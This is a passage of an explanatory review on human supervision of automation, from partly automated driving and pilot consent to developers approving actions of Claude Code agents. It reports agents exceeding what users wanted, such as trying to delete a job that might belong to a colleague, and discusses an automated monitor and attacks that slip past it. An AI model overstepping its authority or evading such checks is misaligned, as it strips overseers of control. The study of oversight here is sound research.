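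These studies vary how much the machine does, so, like the complacency experiments, they do not establish how much work an unclear authority boundary would add. The life-support students had practised with their aid and knew which steps it would take and when it would wait for them. To test clarity, researchers could give everyone the same aid but explain its limits to only half of them. The uninformed half would have to work out, during a fault, whether the aid was allowed to close a valve by itself. If the uninformed half checked more, rated their workload higher and still recovered more slowly, the unclear boundary would be the cause, because both groups would have the same degree of automation.

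## Unclear responsibility in partly automated driving

Driving research comes closest to that test. In several experiments, people used the same car but received different information about what it could do. Most of these experiments involved cars that steer and control their speed on a motorway while the driver remains responsible for watching the road.

### Who drives and who watches

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels:

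| SAE level | Who steers and controls the speed | Who watches the road | What happens at the system's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver | The driver | – |
| 1 | The car does one, the driver the other | The driver | The driver takes over immediately |
| 2 | The car | The driver | The driver takes over immediately, perhaps without warning |
| 3 | The car, in limited conditions | The car | The car asks the person to take over |
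| 4 | The car, in limited conditions | The car | The car needs no help within its limits |
| 5 | The car, in all conditions | The car | – |

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, stress that people using Level 2 automation are still driving, even with their hands and feet off the controls. Authority and responsibility are mismatched because the car steers while the driver must monitor the steering. At Level 3, the car also does the monitoring. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, explain that the person may do something else but must stay ready to respond to a takeover request.

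Like the earlier scales, these levels do not determine who is liable for a crash, so legislators must decide. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, once the government has authorised a car as self-driving, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how it drives itself, and a company is responsible for the driving instead. The person can lose this protection if they do not take over in time after a request.

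The boundary also moves during a trip, because each system is designed to work only in certain conditions, called its operational design domain. Cadillac's Super Cruise, a Level 2 system, worked only on divided motorways in its map when Singer and Jenness tested it in 2019. A light on the steering wheel turned green when the system was steering, pulsed blue when the driver overrode it, and flashed red when the system handed back control, which it did without advance notice. If a driver needs four seconds to take the wheel at 60 miles per hour, the car travels more than 100 metres in that time.

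A Level 3 system has to give the person more time to take over, because they may be reading. UN Regulation 157, an international standard for approving Level 3 systems on motorways, normally allows at least ten seconds before the car starts to bring itself to a stop, though a severe fault can shorten this. The person no longer has to watch the road continuously, but has to work out what is happening on it in those few seconds. Bainbridge described the same problem in process plants.

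Carmakers have not always described the driver's role clearly. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the manuals and publicity for seven Level 2 systems on sale around 2017. Most of these materials used general phrases, such as being "in control", and rarely mentioned distraction or drowsiness. The cars also differed in how they enforced the driver's duties. Tesla's gave a first warning and then at least five stronger ones over the next 37 seconds, while Infiniti's apparently gave none. Drivers of two cars at the same level could therefore get quite different impressions of how much they needed to watch.

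### Workload and attention at Level 2

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared Level 2 with manual driving. They expressed each difference relative to the spread of the scores, so that 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In this table, a positive figure means more with the automation on:

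| Outcome | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Workload, ratings | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Workload, bodily signs | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| Workload, second task | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Doing other things, such as using a phone | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |

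Overall, workload did not clearly differ, but drivers looked away more. The result for other activities is less certain because it came mainly from three simulator samples, which had an average of 0.76. The average on real roads was 0.11 and not statistically significant. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias in the results for workload and other activities, but not for gaze.

An earlier meta-analysis by De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, seemed to show a large drop in workload. They combined 32 studies that rated workload from 0 to 100. The average was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 for adaptive cruise control, and 22.7 for what they called highly automated driving, in which the car both steered and controlled its speed. In a separate set of 12 studies, drivers of highly automated cars completed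 2.6 times as many tasks on a screen as manual drivers.

Vasta and Biondi point out that the earlier analysis relied on ratings, drew mostly on simulator studies and included cars more automated than Level 2. The choice of studies also matters in another way. Only 15 of the 32 compared manual with highly automated driving, and six of those came from Young and Stanton, whose participants also compared figures on a screen as a second task. The average rating fell from 61 to 15 in these six studies, but only from 38 to 28 in the other nine.

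The newer analysis suggests why. In studies that gave drivers something else to do in both conditions, Level 2 reduced rated workload by 0.58. In studies without an extra task, the reduction was 0.06, which was not significant. Automation may therefore feel like a relief mainly to drivers who have something else to do with the attention it frees.

#### What the null result means

The confidence interval for overall workload is narrow enough to make a large average difference unlikely. But the kind of work can change, here from steering to watching, even when the average difference is near zero. The effect on workload may also vary between drivers. In one road study of 16 people, only those with experience of Level 2 rated it as less demanding than manual driving.

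The null result is also weak evidence of how much work proper monitoring would take. Drivers looked away more with the automation on, and their workload might have been higher if they had watched the road as closely as in manual driving. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look away to relieve boredom, which would raise a workload that had become too low. Both explanations are compatible with an average effect of zero.

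The second-task results don't settle this. Responses were slightly slower with automation, which usually means a heavier load, but Vasta and Biondi warn that disengaged people also respond slowly. Even the gaze results are partly ambiguous, because the analysis counted looking at the instrument panel as looking away, although a Level 2 driver has to look there to check what the system is doing. Drivers still looked away more with automation when those glances were excluded, so checking the system cannot explain the whole change.

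Drivers' use of the freed attention depends partly on their instructions. In one study that de Winter and colleagues describe, 12 people followed a military convoy and had to spot objects along the way. They found 47 per cent of the objects with automation and 39 per cent without it. In a simulator study, people who had to do visual tasks such as reading a map noticed 63 per cent of sudden roadside events with automation and 77 per cent without it.

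None of this tests unclear authority directly. Vasta and Biondi compared automation with manual driving and excluded studies of training and other interventions. They also left out Level 3, partly because they found only one road experiment comparing it with manual driving.

### What a name suggests

The name of a system is often the first thing a driver learns about it. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers about five Level 2 systems. Each person was asked about two randomly chosen names without being told which companies used them. According to a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 per cent of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33 per cent or less for each of the other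 names. Those other names included Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems that did not require hands on the wheel.

Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent people who owned or had used Autopilot. That is a reasonable objection to using the figures to predict how owners behave, since few respondents had driven such a car. But the survey shows what expectations a new owner might start with. In another survey, AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018), 40 per cent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to be able to drive the car by themselves.

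#### One car with two names

Singer and Jenness tested whether such expectations affect driving. They recruited 90 people who had never driven a Level 2 car and covered the badges on a Cadillac equipped with Super Cruise. Half the participants learned about a system called "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. The others learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised what it could do. Within each group, people read a booklet, watched a video or rode with a researcher who demonstrated the system.

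Both versions contained the same safety information, but the AutonoDrive video showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and its narrator hurried through the limitations in a flat voice. After the training, the participants drove about 31 miles on a Maryland motorway with a researcher beside them.

Before the drive, 88 of the 90 correctly said that they would have to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. The two groups nevertheless had different ideas of what the car could do, and behaved differently on the road. Global Fleet Management's *ADAS systems inflate automated driving capabilities to users, AAA finds* gives the figures for eating and phone use:

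| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system did not respond to vehicles at the sides | 84% | 44% |
| Would feel more comfortable eating while driving | 27% | 65% |
| Would feel more comfortable using a handheld phone | 13% | 45% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to take back the wheel | 6% | 23% |

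The last row comes from a handover that the researchers planned but did not announce. Near the turning point, the car reached the end of its mapped area, beeped, flashed red and stopped steering. People took an average of 2.7 seconds to grasp the wheel, and the slowest took 12, even though the researcher told some of them to take over. Singer and Jenness chose four seconds as the limit for a safe response, and the groups did not differ significantly by that standard. With so few slow responses, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The type of training did have a significant effect, and people who had seen the live demonstration were the least likely to respond within four seconds.

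Experience with the car did not correct the mistakes. Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group that the car would avoid a collision in each of the eight situations on the questionnaire. Afterwards the groups differed significantly on only three. The gap narrowed because the DriveAssist group had become more confident, not because the AutonoDrive group had become more cautious. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight bend rose from 27 to 62 per cent. Drivers get no evidence of limits they don't encounter on a smooth drive. In an earlier study that Singer and Jenness cite, 15 people used adaptive cruise control on ten drives over two months and tended to forget limitations they had learned about but never encountered.

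This is one of the most direct tests of an unclear boundary, because the machine and its official limits were the same for everyone. "Unclear authority" can mean that drivers don't know who is responsible, or that they don't know which situations the car can handle. Nearly all the drivers knew that they were responsible, but many had the second kind of uncertainty, and it was enough to change their behaviour.

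The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name, because the pictures, tone and emphasis changed with it. Singer and Jenness also did not measure workload or where people looked. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so taking their hands off the wheel was not a mistake, though it may have left drivers less ready to steer. The results support the idea that overstating what a system can do makes people less prepared to intervene, but they do not show whether unclear limits make monitoring more tiring.

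At Level 3, what drivers are told about the system can affect how they take over. Singer and Jenness describe a German simulator experiment in which participants read introductory material that either encouraged or discouraged trust. The more trusting group looked away more, which Level 3 permits, but they were also slower to respond to a critical handover and more likely to crash.

### Telling drivers what their job is

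Czupi and Shi tested whether clearer information could solve the problems that confusing information may cause. Their participants were 37 employees of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, none of whom worked in its automotive engineering division. They watched videos of dashboard displays for seven systems, from adaptive cruise control to remote driving. One group saw descriptive names, such as "Assisted Mode", and for most systems a short reminder, such as "Please supervise and correct". The other group saw names in the style of car advertising, such as "Premium Cruise", without reminders.

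| Question | Descriptive names and reminders | Marketing-style names |
|---|---|---|
| What is your role? | 73% correct | 50% correct |
| Who performs the driving task? | 68% correct | 53% correct |
| How may you behave? | 68% correct | 51% correct |
| Which other activities may you do? | 53% correct | 44% correct |

The difference on the last question was not statistically significant. Even with the better displays, people were wrong about their role more than a quarter of the time, although everyone had read an explanation of the roles beforehand. The advantage of these displays was especially large for the Level 2 system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Czupi and Shi suggest that people find it hard to believe they are still driving when they don't have to hold the wheel. The study measured only understanding, since nobody drove.

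Training can also improve drivers' understanding without improving their decisions. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Effects of training content and approach on drivers understanding* reports two experiments in which every kind of training made people's knowledge of driver assistance more accurate, and training with feedback worked best. When the drivers then faced situations that the systems could not handle reliably, the experiments found no evidence that any type of training led to significantly better decisions. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2026) reports that most drivers neither seek nor receive formal instruction and learn mainly by trial and error.

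One possible reason for the weak results is that a list of limitations is too long to remember. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, therefore compared training on limitations with training focused on the driver's responsibility. They found no difference in what people knew or how much they intended to rely on the system. Both approaches lowered trust in situations where the system might not work.

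A later simulator study, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), did find a difference. In it, 47 people drove a car that monitored their attention, and each faced eight events in which the car had to slow down to avoid a collision. Training about responsibility improved their behaviour compared with no training, but training about limitations did not. With 47 people in three groups, the study is only modest evidence that a simple rule about who must act can be more useful than a list of what the machine cannot do.

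A driver can know they are responsible, watch the road and still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object.

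The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with it. This is a serious problem for any remedy that depends on telling people they are responsible, because a driver must also realise at the moment of danger that the car is not going to brake. After half an hour of good performance, the driver has reason to expect that it will. Cameras that check where a driver is looking cannot detect this mistaken expectation.

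### The 2016 Tesla crash in Florida

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a lorry turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed, so under the Level 2 division of work the driver had to watch for crossing traffic and brake. According to IIHS, the car did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel at the time of the crash. The NTSB found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and the car had detected his hands for only 25 seconds of that time.

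The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on the automation. Either driver could have seen the other vehicle in time to prevent the crash, so by Pritchett's test a more attentive supervisor could have done better.

Besides faulting the driver, the investigators found that Autopilot's design had contributed to his overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. Tesla specified in the manual that the steering function was for motorways without crossing traffic, but the car allowed him to use it on a road with junctions. The driver therefore had to enforce this limit on the system's authority himself. Super Cruise, by comparison, could not be switched on outside its mapped motorways.

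In a separate comment, which Singer and Jenness quote, board member Christopher Hart worried that the name "autopilot" might lead drivers to think they could ignore the road altogether. Nobody can establish whether this driver thought so. He may have misunderstood what the car could do, or he may have understood it and taken the risk after many uneventful miles. A clearer name or manual would help only with a misunderstanding.

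In March 2019 another Tesla with Autopilot on drove under the side of a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car had again not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers. Drivers were still responsible for watching the road after the recall, though the stronger warnings made this duty harder to ignore.

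## When a person must approve the machine's actions

Instead of warning a driver who has already stopped watching, a system can keep the person involved by waiting for permission to act. In aviation this is called management by consent. The machine works towards goals the person has set, but needs the person's agreement before each new phase or critical step. An Airbus A320, for example, will not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the machine does everything the task requires unless the person objects. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, consent is level 5 and exception is closest to level 6.

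A supervisor who manages by exception has to decide when to object. Suppose an air traffic controller is watching an automated system that keeps aircraft apart, and two aircraft are getting close. Stepping in early is hard to justify, because the system would probably have solved the problem and the intervention disrupts other traffic. If the controller waits, they may have to take over in the middle of a conflict with little time left.

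A machine that needs consent does not act until a person approves. This seems to avoid the dilemma, but consent protects people only if they can tell, when asked to approve a proposal, whether it is good. Woods doubted in 1985 that users of decision aids could do this reliably.

### Pilots who approved unsuitable plans

In the most automated of the Georgia Tech cockpits, the simulated pilot only had to confirm the controller's instructions, and never made a mistake in doing so. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well real pilots make such decisions. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, which the pilot could prevent by refusing the computer's proposal or intervening.

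Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the computer does less than the pilot expected, more than the pilot expected, or something different.

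The pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the computer go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the computer did more than they expected. For instance, some flight computers delete all the altitude limits along the descent when the pilot changes the landing runway. The deletion makes sense if the new runway faces the other way, but not if it lies parallel to the old one. A pilot who checks only that the runway has changed will approve the action without noticing that the limits are gone.

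Extra actions are easy to miss, partly because the pilot has no reason to suspect the settings they change. A pilot who expects three changes and sees two knows what to look for, but finding an unexpected fourth means searching through the other settings. Olson and Sarter attribute the pilots' difficulties to poor feedback from the computer combined with trouble predicting what it would do.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control, as one would expect, but also if they had low trust in the automation. Research on complacency would suggest that pilots who distrust the automation detect more conflicts. Perhaps these pilots used the automation less and so knew less about how it behaved, though other explanations are possible.

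The pilots in these experiments knew that the computer needed their consent, but they often did not know everything it would do once they agreed. An authority boundary can therefore establish who approves an action but leave unclear what the approval covers.

### An AI agent that asks first

Software developers now face a similar task many times a day when they use AI agents, which are AI systems that can act through tools, for example by editing files or sending messages. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent for programming. It originally asked users by default for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and uses the term approval fatigue for the way people tend to stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

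Checking requests carefully takes a lot of time when there are many of them. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and a proper check takes 30 seconds, checking everything takes 50 minutes a day, whereas glancing at each request for two seconds takes just over three minutes. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the user will see one about every ten working days, and the remaining checks will find nothing wrong. Someone who supervises several agents receives requests from each of them, so requiring approval also limits the fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise.

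Some of the risky requests arise because the user's instructions left the agent's authority unclear. In a case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent did not know which job the user meant, so it picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to a colleague. An approval request lets the user catch such a mistake only if they read the job's name and recognise that it is the wrong one.

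Many users have decided that approval requests are not worth the trouble and have turned them off, losing the protection that approval provides. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

### One dangerous command in each session

The same article describes an experiment on how well people catch a dangerous command among routine ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

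Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the check blocked 89 per cent. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
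| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, which were the ones that most needed a second opinion.

#### How much of this was fatigue?

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. This drop looks like approval fatigue, which can account for only a small part of the misses. If testers had kept to the early refusal rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and would still have missed 874. Shorter sessions or more breaks would therefore not have prevented most of the misses. Many testers may not have recognised the command as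 dangerous, or may have arrived with a habit of approving.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so measuring the decline also meant comparing different people. If the testers who got through 50 requests had read less carefully from the start, those requests would have changed their behaviour less than the figures suggest.

#### An artificial setting

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing could go wrong in a test environment. Developers might read a command more carefully if it could delete their employer's customer records. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual, in which case developers at work would catch even less. It is hard to know which effect was larger, so 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of what people catch in their own work. The gap between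 the testers and the check is more informative, because the testers could have caught several times as much and still done worse.

A check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so a catch rate is only useful alongside the rate of wrongly blocked actions. In the earlier article, Anthropic reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, but missed 17 per cent (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat approval of one action as permission for a similar one. An automated reviewer can therefore have the same difficulty as the pilots in deciding what an approval covers.

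#### The company's interest

Anthropic commissioned this comparison, and its own product did best. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but the company has an obvious interest in them. It sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment to explain why it was making the automated check the default for many customers. In the same article, it reports that business users of the check submit about 25 per cent more code changes.

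Anthropic invited outsiders to look for weaknesses in the check, and Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions does not keep them safe. But he points out that the check still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the check protects agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

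Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand and in 2.4 per cent of those that used the check. Unlike the experiment's figures, these come from actual work. But users chose between the two methods themselves, and people with riskier projects may prefer to approve each action. That would raise the rate of harm under manual approval even if manual approval worked just as well as the check. An AI model also graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

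Even Anthropic advises users to review the agent's actions themselves, rather than rely on the check, for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before starting. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of requests to take a single action. The company suggests that many people approve single actions by reflex and examine plans more closely.

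That may be true, but the rejection rates do not prove it. How often a person rejects plans or commands depends on how many of them are unsuitable. If 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of commands were unsuitable, someone who judged them all correctly would reject them at these same rates.

A single rejection rate can also hide very different levels of care. Suppose two people each review 1,000 commands, ten of which are dangerous:

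| | Dangerous commands refused, out of 10 | Harmless commands refused, out of 990 | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 9 | 21 | 3% |
| Careless reviewer | 1 | 29 | 3% |

The careful reviewer catches nine times as many dangerous commands, but nobody could tell from the rejection rates.

People also have more reasons to reject a plan than an individual command. A developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, or because seeing it made them realise they had asked for the wrong thing. Rejecting a plan before work starts wastes little effort. Once the developer has agreed to a plan, most of the commands that follow are steps in it, so there should be less to object to.

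People may well still read plans more carefully than commands, since plans are fewer and easier to understand. Researchers could test this by planting equally serious faults in plans and in commands and counting how many people notice each kind. The experiment with 1,053 testers did this for commands only.

### Interrupting instead of approving

A user can supervise an agent by approving its actions in advance, or by letting it work and interrupting when something seems wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 per cent.

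Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. The company also thinks experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in. If Anthropic's interpretation is right, experienced users still supervise the agent but have moved from management by consent to management by exception.

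There are several other explanations, some of which Anthropic raises itself:

- **Default settings.** Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed the settings. Some people may have preferred automatic approval from the start but taken a while to switch it on.
- **Harder work.** Experienced users may give the agent more difficult tasks, which need more human input however closely anyone is watching.
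- **Different people.** The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published them in February 2026, someone had to average about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the beginning.

Following the same people from their first session and comparing their behaviour on similar tasks would help to separate these explanations.

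Anthropic used its AI model Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Most commonly, in 32 per cent of cases, the user corrected the agent or supplied missing technical information. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help. Many interruptions therefore show that a person was present, but not that they were checking for dangerous actions.

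A fall in interventions is just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because there was less to correct, because they had stopped looking, or both.

Users of other agents built on Anthropic's models seem to supervise complex work less closely than simple work. A person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic's explanation for the difference is that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users may do more of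 the complex tasks.

Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It recommends that governments focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The experiment with the testers supports the first recommendation, since approval caught so little. But neither study compared approval with interruption. Researchers could do this by making an agent appear to take a dangerous action while it worked without asking for approval, and recording how many users stopped it in time.

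Interrupting also doesn't help once an irreversible action has happened. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of the actions in its data were irreversible, but an agent that takes 500 actions at that rate will take about four that the user cannot undo. The user therefore needs to know when the agent will stop and ask for approval.

Developers rarely make clear in public when a person must approve an agent's actions. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other publications about agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed how the agent used its tools and 37 clearly showed how it recorded its actions, but only six clearly showed where a person or a rule could stop it. Some developers may have such stopping points without describing them, and the sample was not meant to be representative. Shi and DiFranzo argue that people who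 are constantly asked for approval come to give it superficially, and that their attention should go to actions with serious consequences that are hard to reverse.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Oversight may decline over months or years as well as within a session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because extended use of AI weakens people's ability to understand the work, stay alert and judge critically, all of which oversight requires. In their view, as in Bainbridge's argument about process plants, the better the agent becomes, the less prepared the person is to correct it.

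Their paper states a position, reviews other people's research and draws inferences from it. The evidence closest to their claim concerns software developers. Some report that supervising a coding agent is dull and that they struggle to stay engaged. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers took shortcuts when overseeing agents. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A person who relies on the plan will miss any command that departs from it.

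Other evidence is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with an AI system had weaker brain connectivity, as well as research on loss of skill and on excessive reliance on AI. These findings suggest that people think less about a task when a machine does it for them, but they do not establish that this damages a person's ability to check the machine later.

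The slogan also combines two possible causes, lost skill and fatigue. A developer who delegates coding to an agent may lose skill even if someone else reviews the agent's work. Reviewing hundreds of requests may tire even someone who still writes code every morning. Breaks would help with the fatigue, and practice would help with the lost skill. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would need to follow people who do different mixes of reviewing and hands-on work, and regularly test whether they notice planted errors.

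Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as successes, training may favour agents whose work is easy to approve over agents whose work is correct. Each step is plausible, and there is evidence that people prefer AI systems that agree with them, but the loop as a whole is a prediction.

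They also answer three objections:

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| People will adapt, as they did to search engines | A search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is under way. Agents are also changing too quickly for people to keep up. |
| Better explanations and records will solve the problem | These help, but people rarely read them closely, and they can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. They also do nothing about long hours or reviewers who lack the right skills. |
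| Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary | Nobody has demonstrated this yet, and training on people's approval cannot ensure good oversight if the approval itself is careless. |

They underrate the first objection in their reply. Experienced users interrupt more often, as one would expect if people were learning to supervise agents differently. For the reasons above, this is not strong evidence of adaptation, but it does not look like steady disengagement either. Their reply to the second objection is more convincing. The testers approved most of the dangerous commands even with the command text in front of them, and a longer explanation would have given them more to read. Better information might have helped the pilots more than the testers, because the pilots' difficulties came partly from the computer's poor feedback.

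Adding more agents could make the overseer's job even harder. Mitchell and colleagues point out that when several agents work together, one may fail to give another the information it needs. The overseer might then find nothing wrong with any single request, because the fault lies in what one agent did not pass to the other.

### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for some systems. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while using them. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act's requirements, overseers must be able to:

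- watch for anomalies and interpret the system's output correctly
- stay alert to automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation

A company could meet these requirements without having a person approve every action. It could use management by exception, provided that the overseer can see what the system is doing and stop it.

The duty does not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Council of the EU gave final approval to the change in June 2026.

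Even then, many agents will fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, usually as a safety component, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, including education and the administration of justice. An agent that decides who gets into a university could be covered, but one that helps a programmer build a shopping website probably would not be. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's approach to oversight poorly suits systems meant to work largely without people.

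For the systems the rule does cover, the hardest requirement to meet may be that overseers stay alert to automation bias. A manufacturer can provide a stop button and prove that it works. It can also warn overseers about automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly object that such rules describe what overseers must do but contain little about whether they realistically can.

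Finding out whether a person can supervise an agent would mean testing the two together, for example by planting errors like the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. Such tests are not yet a routine part of evaluating agents. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) review 240 testing practices and warn that having an operator present does not guarantee oversight. They leave the question of whether people can supervise these agents to later research, because answering it requires experiments on people as well as tests of the machine.

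## Designing authority limits that people can monitor

Planting errors can reveal whether people are able to supervise a machine, but not how to make supervision easier. One way to make it easier is to show supervisors how close the machine is to its limits, so that they don't have to remember the limits or work them out.

### Showing the limit

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set gap behind the car in front, but it can brake only moderately. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, simulated a system that used at most a third of the car's braking power, enough to reduce its speed by about 2.7 metres per second every second. Whether that is enough depends on the gap and on how fast it is closing. If the car in front holds a steady speed,

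braking needed = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap).

At 55 miles per hour, the system's gap of 1.5 seconds is about 37 metres, and the system can handle a closing speed of up to about 14 metres per second. With half that gap, it can handle only 10. Drivers don't do this calculation on the road, so they can't easily tell when the car will need help.

Seppelt and Lee displayed the calculation as a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. The shape moved down as the gap shrank, widened as the closing speed rose and grew taller as a collision came nearer. It was a triangle, like a give-way sign, when the driver was catching up with the car in front or keeping pace with it, and a trapezoid when that car was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the limits of the system's braking, and the driver needed to brake if the shape crossed them.

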